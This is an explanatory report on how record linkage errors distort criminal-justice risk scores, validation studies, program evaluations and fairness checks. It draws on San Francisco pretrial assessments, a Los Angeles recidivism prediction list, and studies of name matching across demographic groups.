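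A correct score might not have kept Mims in jail. French's sister told ABC7 News that, according to Rubin's letter, the nonprofit would not have recommended release if the assessment had been right. But the judge was free to release or detain Mims regardless of the recommendation.

It is still unclear how often such mistakes happen in San Francisco. A spokesman for the district attorney told NPR in 2017 that the calculations had been wrong "on many occasions", but gave no number. The sheriff's office has since reviewed 22 assessments and found them 98% accurate, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026). The court objected that the sample was far too small, since the nonprofit completed 8,134 assessments in 2025. The nonprofit's head replied in Mission Local (2026) that the result exceeded the city's benchmark.

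The 98% accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks. The reviewers presumably counted individual answers, because 98% of 22 forms is not a whole number. Twenty-two forms with nine factors each contain 198 answers, so about four were wrong. If those four were on different forms, 18% of the assessments contained an error. If the reviewers only compared each form with the records in its packet, they could have caught a mistake like the one about Mims but not a conviction the search missed.

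In May 2026 the court announced that the county's Adult Probation Department would take over the assessments. It called the nonprofit's supervision reports inaccurate and said the nonprofit had refused to provide financial records (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The city will keep using the PSA.

### When the later arrests go missing too

Researchers test a risk score by checking how many people in each risk category were arrested again, normally by linking the people they scored to later arrest records. As Tahamont and colleagues point out, anyone who doesn't link counts as "not arrested". If police rearrest 40% of a group and the linkage finds 85% of those people, the recorded rearrest rate is 34%, six percentage points too low.

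The definition of an outcome also affects the reported rate. San Francisco's sheriff reported that 94% of the nonprofit's clients stayed out of trouble in 2025, while the court's analysis put the figure at 69.5%. Most of that gap probably comes from what each office counted rather than from matching errors. The sheriff counted people arraigned on a new charge or a violation, and the court counted new arrests, many of which never lead to a charge. The court also assumed that every client stayed in the program until the case ended, so it may have included arrests made after the nonprofit's services had stopped.

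Matching errors are hardest to detect when one error hides both a person's past and future arrests. If a clerk enters the wrong birth date at the booking being scored, that booking may link to neither the person's earlier arrests nor any later ones. The table shows 1,000 invented defendants, 100 of whom have such an error.

| Group (invented example) | People | Truly rearrested | Rearrests that the linkage finds |
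|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier arrest | 400 | 60 (15%) | 60 |
| Earlier arrests, all hidden | 100 | 45 (45%) | 0 |
| Earlier arrests, visible | 500 | 225 (45%) | 225 |

A simple score would call the 500 people with visible arrests high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Police actually rearrest 105 of the 500 low-risk people, or 21%, but a researcher using the linked data sees only 60, or 12%. The rearrest rate among high-risk people is 45% either way. The matching error has put 100 people in the wrong category, and it also makes the score appear to separate the two groups better than it does in the validation study.

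If the wrong birth date had hidden only the earlier arrests, the researcher would have seen the true 21% and might have asked why so many people rated low-risk were rearrested. Adding more defendants doesn't help, because a file of a million people with the same kind of error gives the same 12%. The researcher needs a way to match records that doesn't depend on the birth date, such as fingerprints.

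Validation studies may also test a better-informed score than the one the judge used. Baumgartner notes that the scores judges saw are often not stored, so researchers have to reconstruct them from criminal history files, which may hold more than they did on the day of the hearing. A felony conviction that took two years to reach the Kansas repository, for example, would be missing from the original assessment but present in the reconstruction.

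### Calibrated but wrong about individuals

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among people to whom it gives a 20% chance of rearrest, about 20% are rearrested. A calibrated model can still rank people badly by risk.

Suppose the linkage finds all the later arrests of the 1,000 defendants but still misses the earlier arrests of the 100. A model trained on these data predicts a 21% chance of rearrest for people with no recorded earlier arrest. That is right for the group as a whole, but too high for the 400 real first-time defendants, whose chance is 15%, and much too low for the other 100, whose chance is 45%. The model also ranks those 100 below all the people with visible earlier arrests, although the two groups are equally likely to be rearrested.

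A calibration check cannot reveal this, because it compares the prediction with the average for everyone whose records look the same. If matching errors also hide the later arrests, the model learns 12% instead and is calibrated to the recorded outcomes but not to the real ones.

### Overdose deaths under three linkage methods

A public health study shows how much a risk model's results can change with how its records are linked. In *Comparing person-level matching algorithms to identify risk across disparate datasets*, Ferris, Weiner and colleagues (2022) predicted which Maryland residents would die of an opioid overdose. They started with everyone who filled a controlled-drug prescription in 2015, then added records of arrests for drug or property offenses from 2013 to 2015 and of overdose deaths from 2015 and 2016.

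They linked the files in three ways. An approximate method scored how similar records were in name, birth date, gender, address, phone number and, where available, Social Security number. An exact method required the same first name, last name, gender and birth date, and a stricter version also required the same ZIP code. They then fitted the same kind of model to each linked file.

| | Approximate | Exact | Exact with ZIP code |
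|---|---|---|---|
| People identified | 1,859,445 | 1,910,741 | 2,065,019 |
| People with an arrest | About 8,800 | 8,589 | 3,839 |
| Overdose deaths linked | 1,318 | 1,167 | 605 |
| Model accuracy (AUC) | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| People classed as high-risk | 104,293 | 229,646 | 275,352 |
| Deaths per 1,000 high-risk people | 3.47 | 1.67 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who died than to one who did not. It hardly changed, even though requiring the same ZIP code lost more than half of the deaths that the approximate method had linked. This happened because each model was tested only against the deaths its own linkage had found. Someone whose death did not link counted as alive, so a low score for that person looked correct. An agency that compared only the AUCs would conclude that the three methods were about equally good.

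The choice of matching rule also affected some risk indicators more than others. One indicator flagged patients who had gone to at least five prescribers and five pharmacies within three months. It flagged 4,893 people with approximate matching but only 2,552 with the ZIP code rule, which had split some patients' prescriptions between several identities. The number flagged for high opioid doses did not fall, perhaps because one doctor's prescriptions can be enough to reach that threshold. Similarly, missing one of a defendant's several arrests lowers a count of arrests but does not change a measure of whether the defendant has any.

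The numbers of high-risk people need more caution because Ferris and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each model, the one that best balanced identifying deaths against raising false alarms. With approximate matching, the model identified 68% of the people who died and correctly cleared 84% of those who did not. With exact matching, it identified 87% and cleared 66%. Much of the increase from about 104,000 to 230,000 high-risk people therefore comes from the difference in cutoffs rather than directly from lost records.

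The study also had no ground truth. Some of the extra deaths that the approximate method linked may belong to other people, so the results show how much the methods disagree but not which one was right.

### When the linkage improves after training

An agency that installs better matching software may make its existing model less accurate for a while. In the invented example, suppose the developers trained the model when the linkage missed the earlier arrests of 100 people but found everyone's later ones. The new software recovers the missing histories. All 600 people with earlier arrests now get the right prediction of 45%, so the ranking improves. But the model still predicts 21% for people with no recorded arrest, who are now only the 400 first-time defendants, and their true rate is 15%.

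A model that uses counts of past arrests can misestimate risk for almost everyone who has a record. Suppose it learned to add four percentage points of risk for each arrest found, at a time when searches found 85% of past arrests. For a person with ten past arrests, searches would have found 8.5 on average, adding 34 points. If linkage later becomes complete, the same person receives 40 points with no new arrests. If the county recommends detention above a fixed score, it will then recommend detention for more people.

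The new software also changes recorded outcomes. If the old software had missed both the earlier and the later arrests of the 100 people, the recorded rearrest rate for all 1,000 would have been 28.5%. The new software would raise it to the true 33%, and an official might easily mistake the increase for a rise in crime or a failure of the release policy. To avoid this, the agency can run the old and new software on the same past cases, then retrain the model and reset its cutoffs before switching.

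False links distort training in another way. *FlexRL* (2026), which introduces a free record linkage program, considers a straight-line model predicting an outcome in one file from a measurement in another. If false links occur at random, the measurement and outcome in a falsely linked pair are unrelated, so the slope among those pairs is zero. If 10% of links are false, the slope estimated from all linked pairs will be about 10% too small. A risk model trained on such data would give too little weight to criminal history.

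### Why programs look less effective than they are

Researchers also use linked records to test whether a program, such as job training after prison, reduces rearrests. Tahamont and colleagues worked out how linkage errors affect the results of a randomized experiment.

Let p be the true share of a group that police rearrest. Let m be the missed rate, the share of rearrested people whom the linkage shows as not arrested. Let f be the false rate, the share of people without a new arrest to whom the linkage gives someone else's. The recorded rearrest rate is then

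(1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f) × p.

The treatment and control groups have different values of p, but random assignment should give them the same m and f. When the researcher subtracts one recorded rate from the other, the f at the front cancels out, which leaves

observed effect = true effect × (1 − m − f).

If a program cuts the rearrest rate from 50% to 37.5%, its true effect is 12.5 percentage points. But if record matching misses 18% of the people who were rearrested and wrongly links a rearrest to 2% of those who were not, a study of the program will on average find a drop of only 10 points.

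The two error rates count equally in this formula, so strict matching can hide more of a program's effect than methods that allow some false links. Only exact matching avoided false links in the messiest version of the Oregon data, but with the error rates from that version, it would leave 60% of the program's effect visible, compared with 78% for active learning and 85% for supervised learning.

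A smaller effect is also harder to distinguish from chance. Tahamont and colleagues calculated how often an experiment with 500 people would fail to detect a real reduction of a quarter from a base rate of 50%. Without linkage errors, the risk is about 20%, which researchers commonly accept. It rises to 28% with a total error rate of 10%, and to 39% with a total error rate of 20%. The researchers would need about 750 people instead of 500 to bring the risk back to about 20%.

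Very large experiments can tolerate more matching error. With 2,000 people and the same program, the effect would go undetected only about 3% of the time, even at a total error rate of 30%. But errors still matter in a large experiment if the effect is small and the outcome less common. With 3,000 people and a 15% reduction from a base rate of 30%, the effect would go undetected about 25% of the time without errors and 40% of the time with a total error rate of 15%.

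If researchers know m and f, they can recover the true effect by dividing the observed effect by 1 − m − f. In the example, 10 divided by 0.8 is 12.5. The division corrects the estimate but does not make the experiment better at detecting an effect, because it enlarges the margin of error by the same factor. It also requires knowing the missed rate, and *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) describes missed links as particularly difficult to detect.

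Reporting the result as a percentage reduction helps if the linkage only misses matches. With a missed-match rate of 20% and no false links, the recorded rates are 40% and 30%, still a reduction of a quarter. With a false-link rate of 20% and no missed matches, they are 60% and 50%, a reduction of only a sixth.

### When the error rate varies

The formula is valid only if the program and control groups have equal error rates, and these can differ if a program keeps better records of its own participants. Suppose a training program has no effect, and police rearrest 40% of both groups. Staff have copied each participant's full name and birth date from an identity card, so the linkage finds 95% of the participants' rearrests but only 85% of the control group's. The recorded rates are then 38% and 34%, and the program appears to increase rearrests. Researchers can prevent this by linking both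 groups' records using identifying details collected before people were assigned to groups.

The formula can also fail if both the error rate and the program's effect differ between groups. For example, if a program works best for people who move often, and their records are the hardest to link, the study will underestimate the benefit by more than the average error rate implies.

Recent statistical research has focused on errors that vary in this way. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) simulated linked files in which the chance of a correct match depended on the same variable that predicted the outcome. Every correction it tested worked better than ignoring the errors, but one that assumed the same match rate for all records had roughly twice the bias of one that modeled how the rate varied. *Causal Secondary Analysis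 of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) also lets the chance of a correct match depend on characteristics such as age and sex.

Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Record Linkage*, examined how raising the match threshold to reduce false links affects bias in studies that drop everyone who doesn't link. The total bias has two parts. False links attach one person's outcome to another person's treatment, which weakens the estimated effect. A higher threshold reduces that part, but it also changes who remains in the study, because people with distinctive details are easier to link. The estimate may then be accurate for people with rare surnames but wrong for the population as a whole.

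Researchers can partly correct for the change in who is in the linked data by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely link, provided enough of them remain. Robach and colleagues conclude that in some settings researchers should not estimate an effect from linked data. They tested their methods on simulated data and a study of women's health, not on arrest records.

A rearrest study usually keeps people whose records don't link to a later arrest and counts them as not rearrested. Raising the match threshold leaves the sample unchanged but increases the share of rearrests the study misses, so people with common names and inconsistent records seem to do better than they did.

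## A prediction system built on matched case records in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanors in the city, and many of its defendants return repeatedly with minor cases. The office set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit to reduce these returns, partly by arranging social services instead of an ordinary sentence. This requires working out what each person needs and who can provide it, but prosecutors had heavy caseloads and short deadlines. Some of their files existed only on paper, and no identification number linked a person's cases.

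The unit wanted to know in advance who was likely to return, so that staff could have a plan ready. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues built a model that produced a list of 150 people for this purpose. A missed match has a different effect here than in a bail decision, where a conviction missing from a PSA assessment usually lowers the score and so favors release. In Los Angeles, a missing case could make someone look unlikely to return, and that person could miss a chance of help.

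### Turning cases into people

The records came from the office's case management system and covered 1995 to 2017. They included jail bookings, charges, court appearances, outcomes and demographic details, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use.

To work out which cases belonged to the same person, the team used pgdedupe, a free tool from the fellowship program Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), announced in *Introducing pgdedupe!* (2017). It runs dedupe, the active learning program that Tahamont and colleagues later tested on Oregon court records. Pgdedupe first merges identical rows, because large numbers of exact copies make it hard for dedupe to find good blocking rules. Dedupe then uses the user's answers about sample pairs to match records that are not identical. Finally, the user can have pgdedupe merge groups that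 agree exactly on chosen fields.

The documentation for DSSG's *pgdedupe* gives surname and Social Security number as an example of fields that may be enough for this last step. Such a rule would link a person's records if a clerk had garbled the first name, but not if the person had changed their surname. The tool's sample file contains 9,500 invented people and 500 added twins, presumably because twins are easy to merge by mistake.

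In Los Angeles, the team matched case records by name, birth date, address, driver's license number and a state identification number. This linked 2,456,365 cases to 1,531,534 people, or about 1.6 cases each. The average can't show how accurate the matching was, because missed matches make the number of people too high, false matches make it too low, and nobody knows the true number.

Rodolfa and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the linkage. The Oregon tests are somewhat concerning because dedupe's default settings missed most of the true matches in a file of 200,000 records, and the Los Angeles file was 12 times as large. But Tahamont and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. The Los Angeles team also had two identification numbers to match on, which should have settled many doubtful pairs wherever staff had recorded them. The linkage was therefore probably much better than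 the worst Oregon results, though how much better is unknown.

### The list of 150

The model predicted whether a person would have a new booking or a new case within six months. Its features came from the linked history.

To match how the office would have used the model, Rodolfa and colleagues trained it on events up to a certain date, used it to choose 150 people, and counted how many of them returned in the following six months. A test on randomly chosen records would be easier to pass, because the model could be trained on events that happened after the ones it had to predict.

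| Group | Returned within six months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's 150 people, early 2017 | 109 | 73% |
| The model's 150 people, later data | 104 | 69% |
| 150 eligible people chosen at random | 6 or 7 expected | 4.4% |

The model did about 16 times better than chance in early 2017, which is a strong result for the task. The drop of five people on later data is small enough to be luck. If a listed person doesn't return, the office has wasted some staff time on a plan, which is much less harmful than detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

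If the 4.4% rate applied to all 415,614 eligible people, about 18,300 of them returned within six months. The list of 150 people would have included fewer than 1% of them, even if everyone on it had returned.

### Too few Hispanic people on the list

Rodolfa and colleagues judged the list's fairness by the model's recall, which is the share of returning people who were on the list. (Linkage recall applies the same idea to matching records.) They wanted this share to be equal across racial and ethnic groups. Equal recall suits a list used to offer help, because the most serious error is leaving out someone who needs it. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that unequal rates of false alarms are likely to be a bigger concern when a prediction leads to punishment.

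The model selected too few Hispanic people by this standard. The researchers corrected this by giving each group its own score threshold while keeping the list at 150 people. The invented example below shows how this works for a list of 100 people. The percentages are the model's recall in each group.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who will return | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
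| Places on the list, one threshold for all | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Returning people on that list | 60 (6%) | 15 (3%) | 75 (5%) |
| Places on the list, separate thresholds | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Returning people on that list | 48 (4.8%) | 24 (4.8%) | 72 (4.8%) |

Separate thresholds move 20 places from group A to group B. The 20 people who lose their places include 12 who will return, and the 20 who replace them include 9 who will, so the list includes three fewer people who will return.

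In Los Angeles, the correction lowered the share of listed people who returned by about the same amount, from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 people to 106. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that the drop is small because the list is short. Only people with very high scores get near the threshold, and many of those just below it will return too, so replacing one person with another lowers the share only slightly. A longer list would include people with lower scores, and the same correction might then lower the share more.

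Separate thresholds also mean that two people with the same score can get different treatment because of their ethnicity. The researchers leave the legal implications to future work.

### What the linkage settled before the model ran

Only people with more than one prior interaction, 27% of those the linkage had identified, were eligible for the list. A matching error could therefore remove someone before the model calculated any score.

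A woman might have two theft cases, one under her maiden name and one under her married name. If pgdedupe misses the match, she appears in the data as two women with one case each, and neither is eligible. A third case under either name would make her eligible, but her recorded history would be missing one case. The rule is therefore most likely to wrongly exclude people with exactly two cases, because a single missed match makes them ineligible.

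The number of people affected is unknown, but even a low error rate would matter in a file this large. About 1.1 million of the identified people were not eligible. If 2% of them, or 22,000, were really 11,000 people whose two cases had been split between two identities, the office would have overlooked about 11,000 people who met its rule.

False matches have the opposite effect. They turn two strangers with one case each into a single person with two cases, who is eligible. The combined history also makes a high score more likely, and a new case against either of them counts as a return. A test on past data would then count the prediction as correct, though staff would probably notice the mistake when they opened the files to prepare a plan.

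Missed matches also affect the 73% figure. Some of the 41 people who apparently did not return may have done so under a name or birth date that pgdedupe did not link to them, which would mean the model performed better than it appeared to. Without accuracy figures for the linkage, we cannot tell whether the true share is above or below 73%.

The fairness correction has a related weakness, because the researchers could calculate recall only for people who were eligible. Suppose that two groups each include 1,000 people who truly have enough prior interactions to be eligible and who will return. The linkage identifies 950 of them as eligible in one group and 800 in the other. If the researchers set thresholds that reach 6% of the eligible returning people in each group, the list includes 57 people from the first and 48 from the second. Recall appears equal at 6%, but the real figures are 5.7%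 and 4.8%. No threshold can put the missing people on the list, because they have no score.

Rodolfa and colleagues don't report linkage accuracy, either overall or by group, so nobody can attribute the low number of Hispanic people on the list to linkage or to any other cause. If Hispanic people's records were harder to match, their histories would look shorter and their scores would be lower. But the same disparity could appear with perfect linkage if their recorded histories predicted their returns less well. The linkage may also have hidden part of the disparity by removing Hispanic people from the calculation altogether.

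The office could have checked this by hiding driver's license numbers that appear in several cases, as agencies can do with SIDs, and comparing across groups how many people's records pgdedupe still linked. The result would not cover people without a license.

### Later research by the same team

The team's next paper did not use the Los Angeles records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists only the original study as having used them by 2022.

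Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani checked whether disparities could be reduced with as little loss of accuracy in four other settings: mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose, California; school dropout in El Salvador; and a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects. The unadjusted models had large disparities in all four. Separate thresholds greatly reduced them, and the share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point. The small loss of accuracy in Los Angeles was therefore not a chance result, at least for short lists that allocate help.

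The Kansas project most resembles the one in Los Angeles. The Kansas county wanted to offer mental health services to 500 people at risk of being booked into jail in the next year. Before the adjustment, the model's recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Afterwards, recall was nearly equal for the two groups. The results were less stable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of those considered, because thresholds based on a small group carry over less reliably to new data.

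On past data, the Kansas model did only 12% better than a ranking by the number of bookings in the previous year. Much of a complicated model's predictive power may therefore come from a count of recent bookings, which is accurate only if each person's records are linked correctly. The study compared ways of setting thresholds and did not test different ways of linking records.

### What became of the system

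When Rodolfa and colleagues published their results in January 2020, they were still exploring how to deploy the system. There is no sign that the office ever used the list.

The best evidence comes from the office's response to the City Council, which in 2023 asked it to describe every program it had to prevent crimes through outreach or keep cases out of court. The reply, the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Existing Programs and Data Within the Office of the City Attorney* (2024), covers mediation, tobacco enforcement, several kinds of diversion and help with clearing old tickets. It mentions no predictive model and no advance list of people. The office could have described its programs without mentioning the software behind them, but a list of people likely to return is so close to what the Council asked about that the office would probably have included it.

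Several of the programs choose people only after they have returned with a new case. In one program for young adults with gang-related misdemeanors, the prosecutor and defense lawyer review the defendant's criminal history after the defendant pleads guilty or no contest. If the office's records omit an earlier case, the lawyers may miss it.

The unit that commissioned the list also created LA DOOR, an outreach program for people at risk of a new misdemeanor case related to drug use, mental illness or homelessness, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Criminal Justice* page. The program reaches much the same people as the model in a different way, but it is not a replacement for the model, since it received its first state funding in 2017. *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR* (Labriola, Sobol and colleagues, 2023) describes a mobile team that visits five places, one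 each weekday, and approaches anyone who might want help. The City Attorney's office chose the places using arrest data and advice from the police.

LA DOOR looks up a person's record only after meeting them. Someone who wants to join signs a waiver, and the office then checks for any past or current involvement with the justice system. A missed match should do less harm here than it would have on the list, because one past contact is enough to qualify and the person can mention a former name. Housing is an exception, because the program generally doesn't house people with certain histories, such as a violent felony charge in the past five years, and a missed match could let in someone the rule was meant to exclude.

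The program's evaluators, Labriola and colleagues, had less criminal history data than the model's developers. For the 1,102 clients who enrolled between January 2020 and February 2023, they had only yes-or-no data on whether a client had a prior arrest, had a prior conviction, or was under supervision during the program. The City Attorney's Office was responsible for collecting this data by reviewing each client's record. The evaluators could not get police or state justice department records in time, and they had no clear comparison group with data on new arrests.

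## Who loses more of their history, and whom that harms

Matching errors affect some people more than others. Software can easily link a person's records when the name, birth date and address are the same in each one. It makes more errors with people who marry, move often, use several names or come from a country with a different alphabet.

### Why some records are harder to link

Dana Reyes's earlier theft case was missing from her history because she took her husband's surname. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* says about 80% of women adopt a spouse's surname, but only as a rough figure for setting up a simulation. In *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results*, Lam, Ziyad and colleagues (2024) compared yearly copies of a US voter file from 2011 to 2021 and found 485,807 last-name changes, almost four times the number of first-name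 changes.

Many Spanish speakers have two surnames. One clerk may file María García López under García and another under López, although both read her papers correctly. According to *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage*, most name-cleaning procedures were developed in an English-speaking setting and work less well elsewhere. Researchers have written phonetic codes for Spanish names, but these can't match García to López.

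A name from another alphabet can have several correct Latin spellings. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested name matching with names from public sanctions lists. Matching by similar spelling found all 200 names written exactly as on the list, but only 181 of 200 Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling and 138 of 200 Arabic-origin names. Adding embeddings raised the last two figures to 192 and 148. Automatic conversion into Latin letters also does little to solve the problem. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), five conversion schemes reproduced the Latin spelling on record for at most 4.5% of names.

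Short names suffer more from a single typing error. FastLink counts "Reyes" and "Reyez" as partial agreement. "Kim" and "Kin" are also one letter apart, but their Jaro-Winkler similarity is only 0.82, so fastLink counts them as different names. This may be one reason why immigrants from East Asia had among the lowest linkage rates in an Ontario project, *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident data...*

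Common names also make false matches more likely. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) linked people with US doctorates to scientific publications. For East Asian names, only about 6% of the candidate links suggested by name were correct. This figure describes the candidates before a model sorted them, so it shows that a shared common name is weak evidence of a match, not how often the finished linkage was wrong.

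Birth dates and addresses can also fail to link a person's records. If a person without papers does not know their birth date, a clerk may enter January 1 of a likely year. Many other people will have the same date on file, and the next clerk may guess a different year. Someone who sleeps in shelters may give a new address at every booking. A matching address could still have linked Reyes's records, but a person without a stable home rarely has one.

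### Deaths that only an alias could link

The best evidence on names from a justice population comes from an Australian study, *The importance of including aliases in data linkage with vulnerable populations* (Tibble, Law and colleagues, 2018). It followed 51,263 young people whom the Queensland youth justice system had dealt with between 1993 and 2014. The researchers compared all of each person's recorded names, documented or not, with the national death register, then checked which links depended on an alias. They counted any record as an alias if its details differed from the documented ones, whether because of a typing error, a nickname or a lie. Queensland had given each person a number, so the researchers knew which aliases belonged to the same person.

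Searching by documented names found 1,309 deaths, and searching by aliases found another 209. A search without aliases would have missed 13.8% of these 1,518 deaths. Among women and girls, 24% of the links depended on an alias, compared with 12% among men and boys. Surname changes at marriage can't fully explain this difference, because women and girls were also more likely to have more than one first name on file (25%, compared with 14% of men and boys).

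Adding aliases could also have added false matches. To check, Tibble and colleagues looked for deaths dated before a person's last contact with youth justice and deaths linked to two people. Even if all these were errors, the false-match rate would be about the same with an alias (6.2%) as without one (6.4%). But they had no independent ground truth. Even with aliases, the linkage could miss a death registered under a name that Queensland never recorded, so the real share of missed deaths could be higher.

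Many agencies overwrite a false name with the correct one, according to Gross and Mueller-Smith. This may discard the detail that would link the person's next arrest to their earlier record. Keeping the false name as an alias avoids this.

### Differences by race and ethnicity

Minority groups often have lower linkage rates, but not always. *Data Linkage*, a review from 2010, covers fourteen studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven found lower rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one, the result depended on the linkage method. In the last, Australian-born mothers' records were linked less often than other mothers' records, because more Australian-born mothers had used private hospitals that did not record full names.

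Newer results are just as mixed. In the English hospital records that Harron and colleagues studied, Asian patients had slightly fewer errors in their details overall than white patients, but more errors in their birth dates. Magee, Fortenberry and colleagues (2021), in *Two-year prevalence rates of mental health and substance use disorder diagnoses*, linked 22,939 people arrested in Indianapolis in 2016 to medical records. They matched 94.3%, and the rest were more likely than those matched to be white and male. Some of the unmatched people may never have visited a hospital in the network, so the missing matches may not all be linkage errors.

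Of the unmatched people in Indianapolis, 5.5% had more than one arrest that year, compared with 20.5% of the whole group. Perhaps each extra arrest gave the software another version of the name and address to try. If so, a contact with the police may be harder to link when the person has had few earlier ones.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Fellegi-Sunter model on 62,000 hand-checked pairs of Indiana records. F1 scores ranged from 85 to 99 across racial groups and from 88 to 99 across ethnic groups. The model linked the records of White, Black and Asian patients less accurately in the newborn screening data than in data from the state's health network.

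Barboi and colleagues report the lowest linkage recall in any racial group as 85% in the summary but 58% in the results. The 58% is probably a mistake, because recall that low would limit the F1 score to 73 even if every link were correct, and the lowest F1 score they report is 85.

### Testing matching software for fairness

In *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues tested 13 matching programs. For one test, they used a public set of criminal records to make a fictional no-fly list and passenger list. Black people made up 52% of the no-fly list but 20% of the passengers. The researchers randomly changed letters in the names on the no-fly list, then had the programs match the two lists by first name, last name and race.

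The conventional programs that could handle the file made no errors. The five based on neural networks did, as the table shows.

| Program | True matches found, Black people | True matches found, white people | Links that were wrong, Black people | Links that were wrong, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMatcher | 89% | 86% | 20% | 18% |
| Ditto | 76% | 82% | 31% | 22% |
| GNEM | 84% | 84% | 17% | 9% |
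| HierMatcher | 72% | 74% | 22% | 16% |
| MCAN | 54% | 57% | 19% | 5% |

The programs missed matches at fairly similar rates in the two groups, but links for Black people were more often wrong. Shahbazi and colleagues had expected this, because members of a group that makes up more of the list have more people they can be confused with. The same could happen in a state's criminal history file if police arrest one group more often. The test did not measure the effect of aliases or name changes at marriage, because its spelling changes were random.

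Overall accuracy would not have shown the difference. Fewer than 1% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that linked nobody would have been right more than 99% of the time for both groups. Shahbazi and colleagues recommend comparing the groups on the share of true matches found and the share of links that are correct.

A difference between groups can also appear only at some thresholds. Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, tested a matching program on scientific publications and compared papers by women with all others. The AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, was almost the same for both, at 93.3% and 93.9%, but at middling thresholds the program found clearly different shares of the true matches. An agency therefore needs to test at the threshold it uses, and again whenever it changes that threshold.

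### Two groups with the same history

Suppose everyone in two groups has three past arrests. A search finds each arrest independently, with probability 0.95 in group A and 0.80 in group B.

| Past arrests found | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Average number found | 2.85 | 2.40 |

The gap between the groups is 15 percentage points for a single arrest and about 35 points for the complete history. But the groups would hardly differ if a score used only whether a person had any past arrest, because the search finds at least one arrest for over 99% of people in both groups.

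Which group the gap harms depends on what officials do with the score. Suppose a county detains everyone with three visible arrests. Out of 1,000 people in each group who have three arrests, it detains 857 in group A and 512 in group B. The county treats group B more leniently only because its records are harder to link. If the county uses the same rule to offer housing, it overlooks 488 people who qualify in group B and 143 in group A. The Los Angeles list was also used to offer help, although nobody knows whether missed matches contributed to its shortage of Hispanic people.

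False matches harm different people than missed matches do. Suppose the search also attributes a stranger's three arrests to 1% of first-time defendants in group A and 4% in group B, where more people share a name. Under the detention rule, the county would wrongly detain 10 of every 1,000 first-time defendants in group A and 40 in group B. Group B would have both more repeat defendants who go free and more first-time defendants in jail for someone else's record. An average score for the group would show neither problem. Under the housing rule, the same false matches would give places to people who don't qualify, which wastes money but harms those people less than wrongful detention would.

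### When police arrest one group more often

Linkage errors are only one reason a history may not reflect what a person has done. For the same offense, police are more likely to arrest people from some groups than from others. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used court records from Harris County, Texas, from 1992 to 2012 to estimate how much this affects risk scores.

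They first calculated four scores for 10,000 people and compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. The gaps were small. But two people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offenses, so the researchers also estimated the offenses that had not led to an arrest:

1. They took arrest rates for each group from national surveys. One asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving, and the other asks crime victims about theft, violence and sexual offenses.
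2. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate. If police arrest someone for 20% of offenses, for example, 100 arrests imply 500 offenses.
3. They assigned a share of the unseen offenses to people in the file at random, giving more to those with arrests for the same kind of offense.
4. They compared Black and white people again, this time matching them on estimated offenses.

The table shows how much higher Black people scored on average, as a percentage of each score's full range.

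| Risk score | Similar arrests | Similar estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction score | 0.5 | 4.5 |

On the PSA's scale of 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point on average. Many people's scores would not change, while others would rise by a whole point.

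The estimates depend on many assumptions, because nobody knows which individuals committed the unseen offenses. National arrest rates may also be wrong for Harris County. When Zilka and colleagues varied the main assumptions, the gap between Black and white people remained. When they assumed an arrest rate for Black people that was five times higher, the PSA new-arrest gap doubled. Their results for Hispanic people were much less stable, partly because the victim survey included too few of them.

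Missed matches shorten people's recorded histories, but this may not offset the lengthening caused by unequal policing, partly because the two may affect different groups. The Harris County gap, for example, was larger for men than for women, while in Queensland missing aliases hid more of the deaths of women and girls.

The errors can cancel out in a group's average and still affect individuals. Suppose everyone in two groups commits 20 offenses. Police make an arrest for 20% of these offenses in group A and 25% in group B, so people in group A have four arrests each and people in group B have five. The search finds every arrest in group A. In group B it finds the full history of 80% of people and nothing for the other 20%, who have changed their names. Both groups now average four visible arrests. But most people in group B have five visible arrests, one more than people in group A who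 behaved the same way, and the rest look like first-time defendants.

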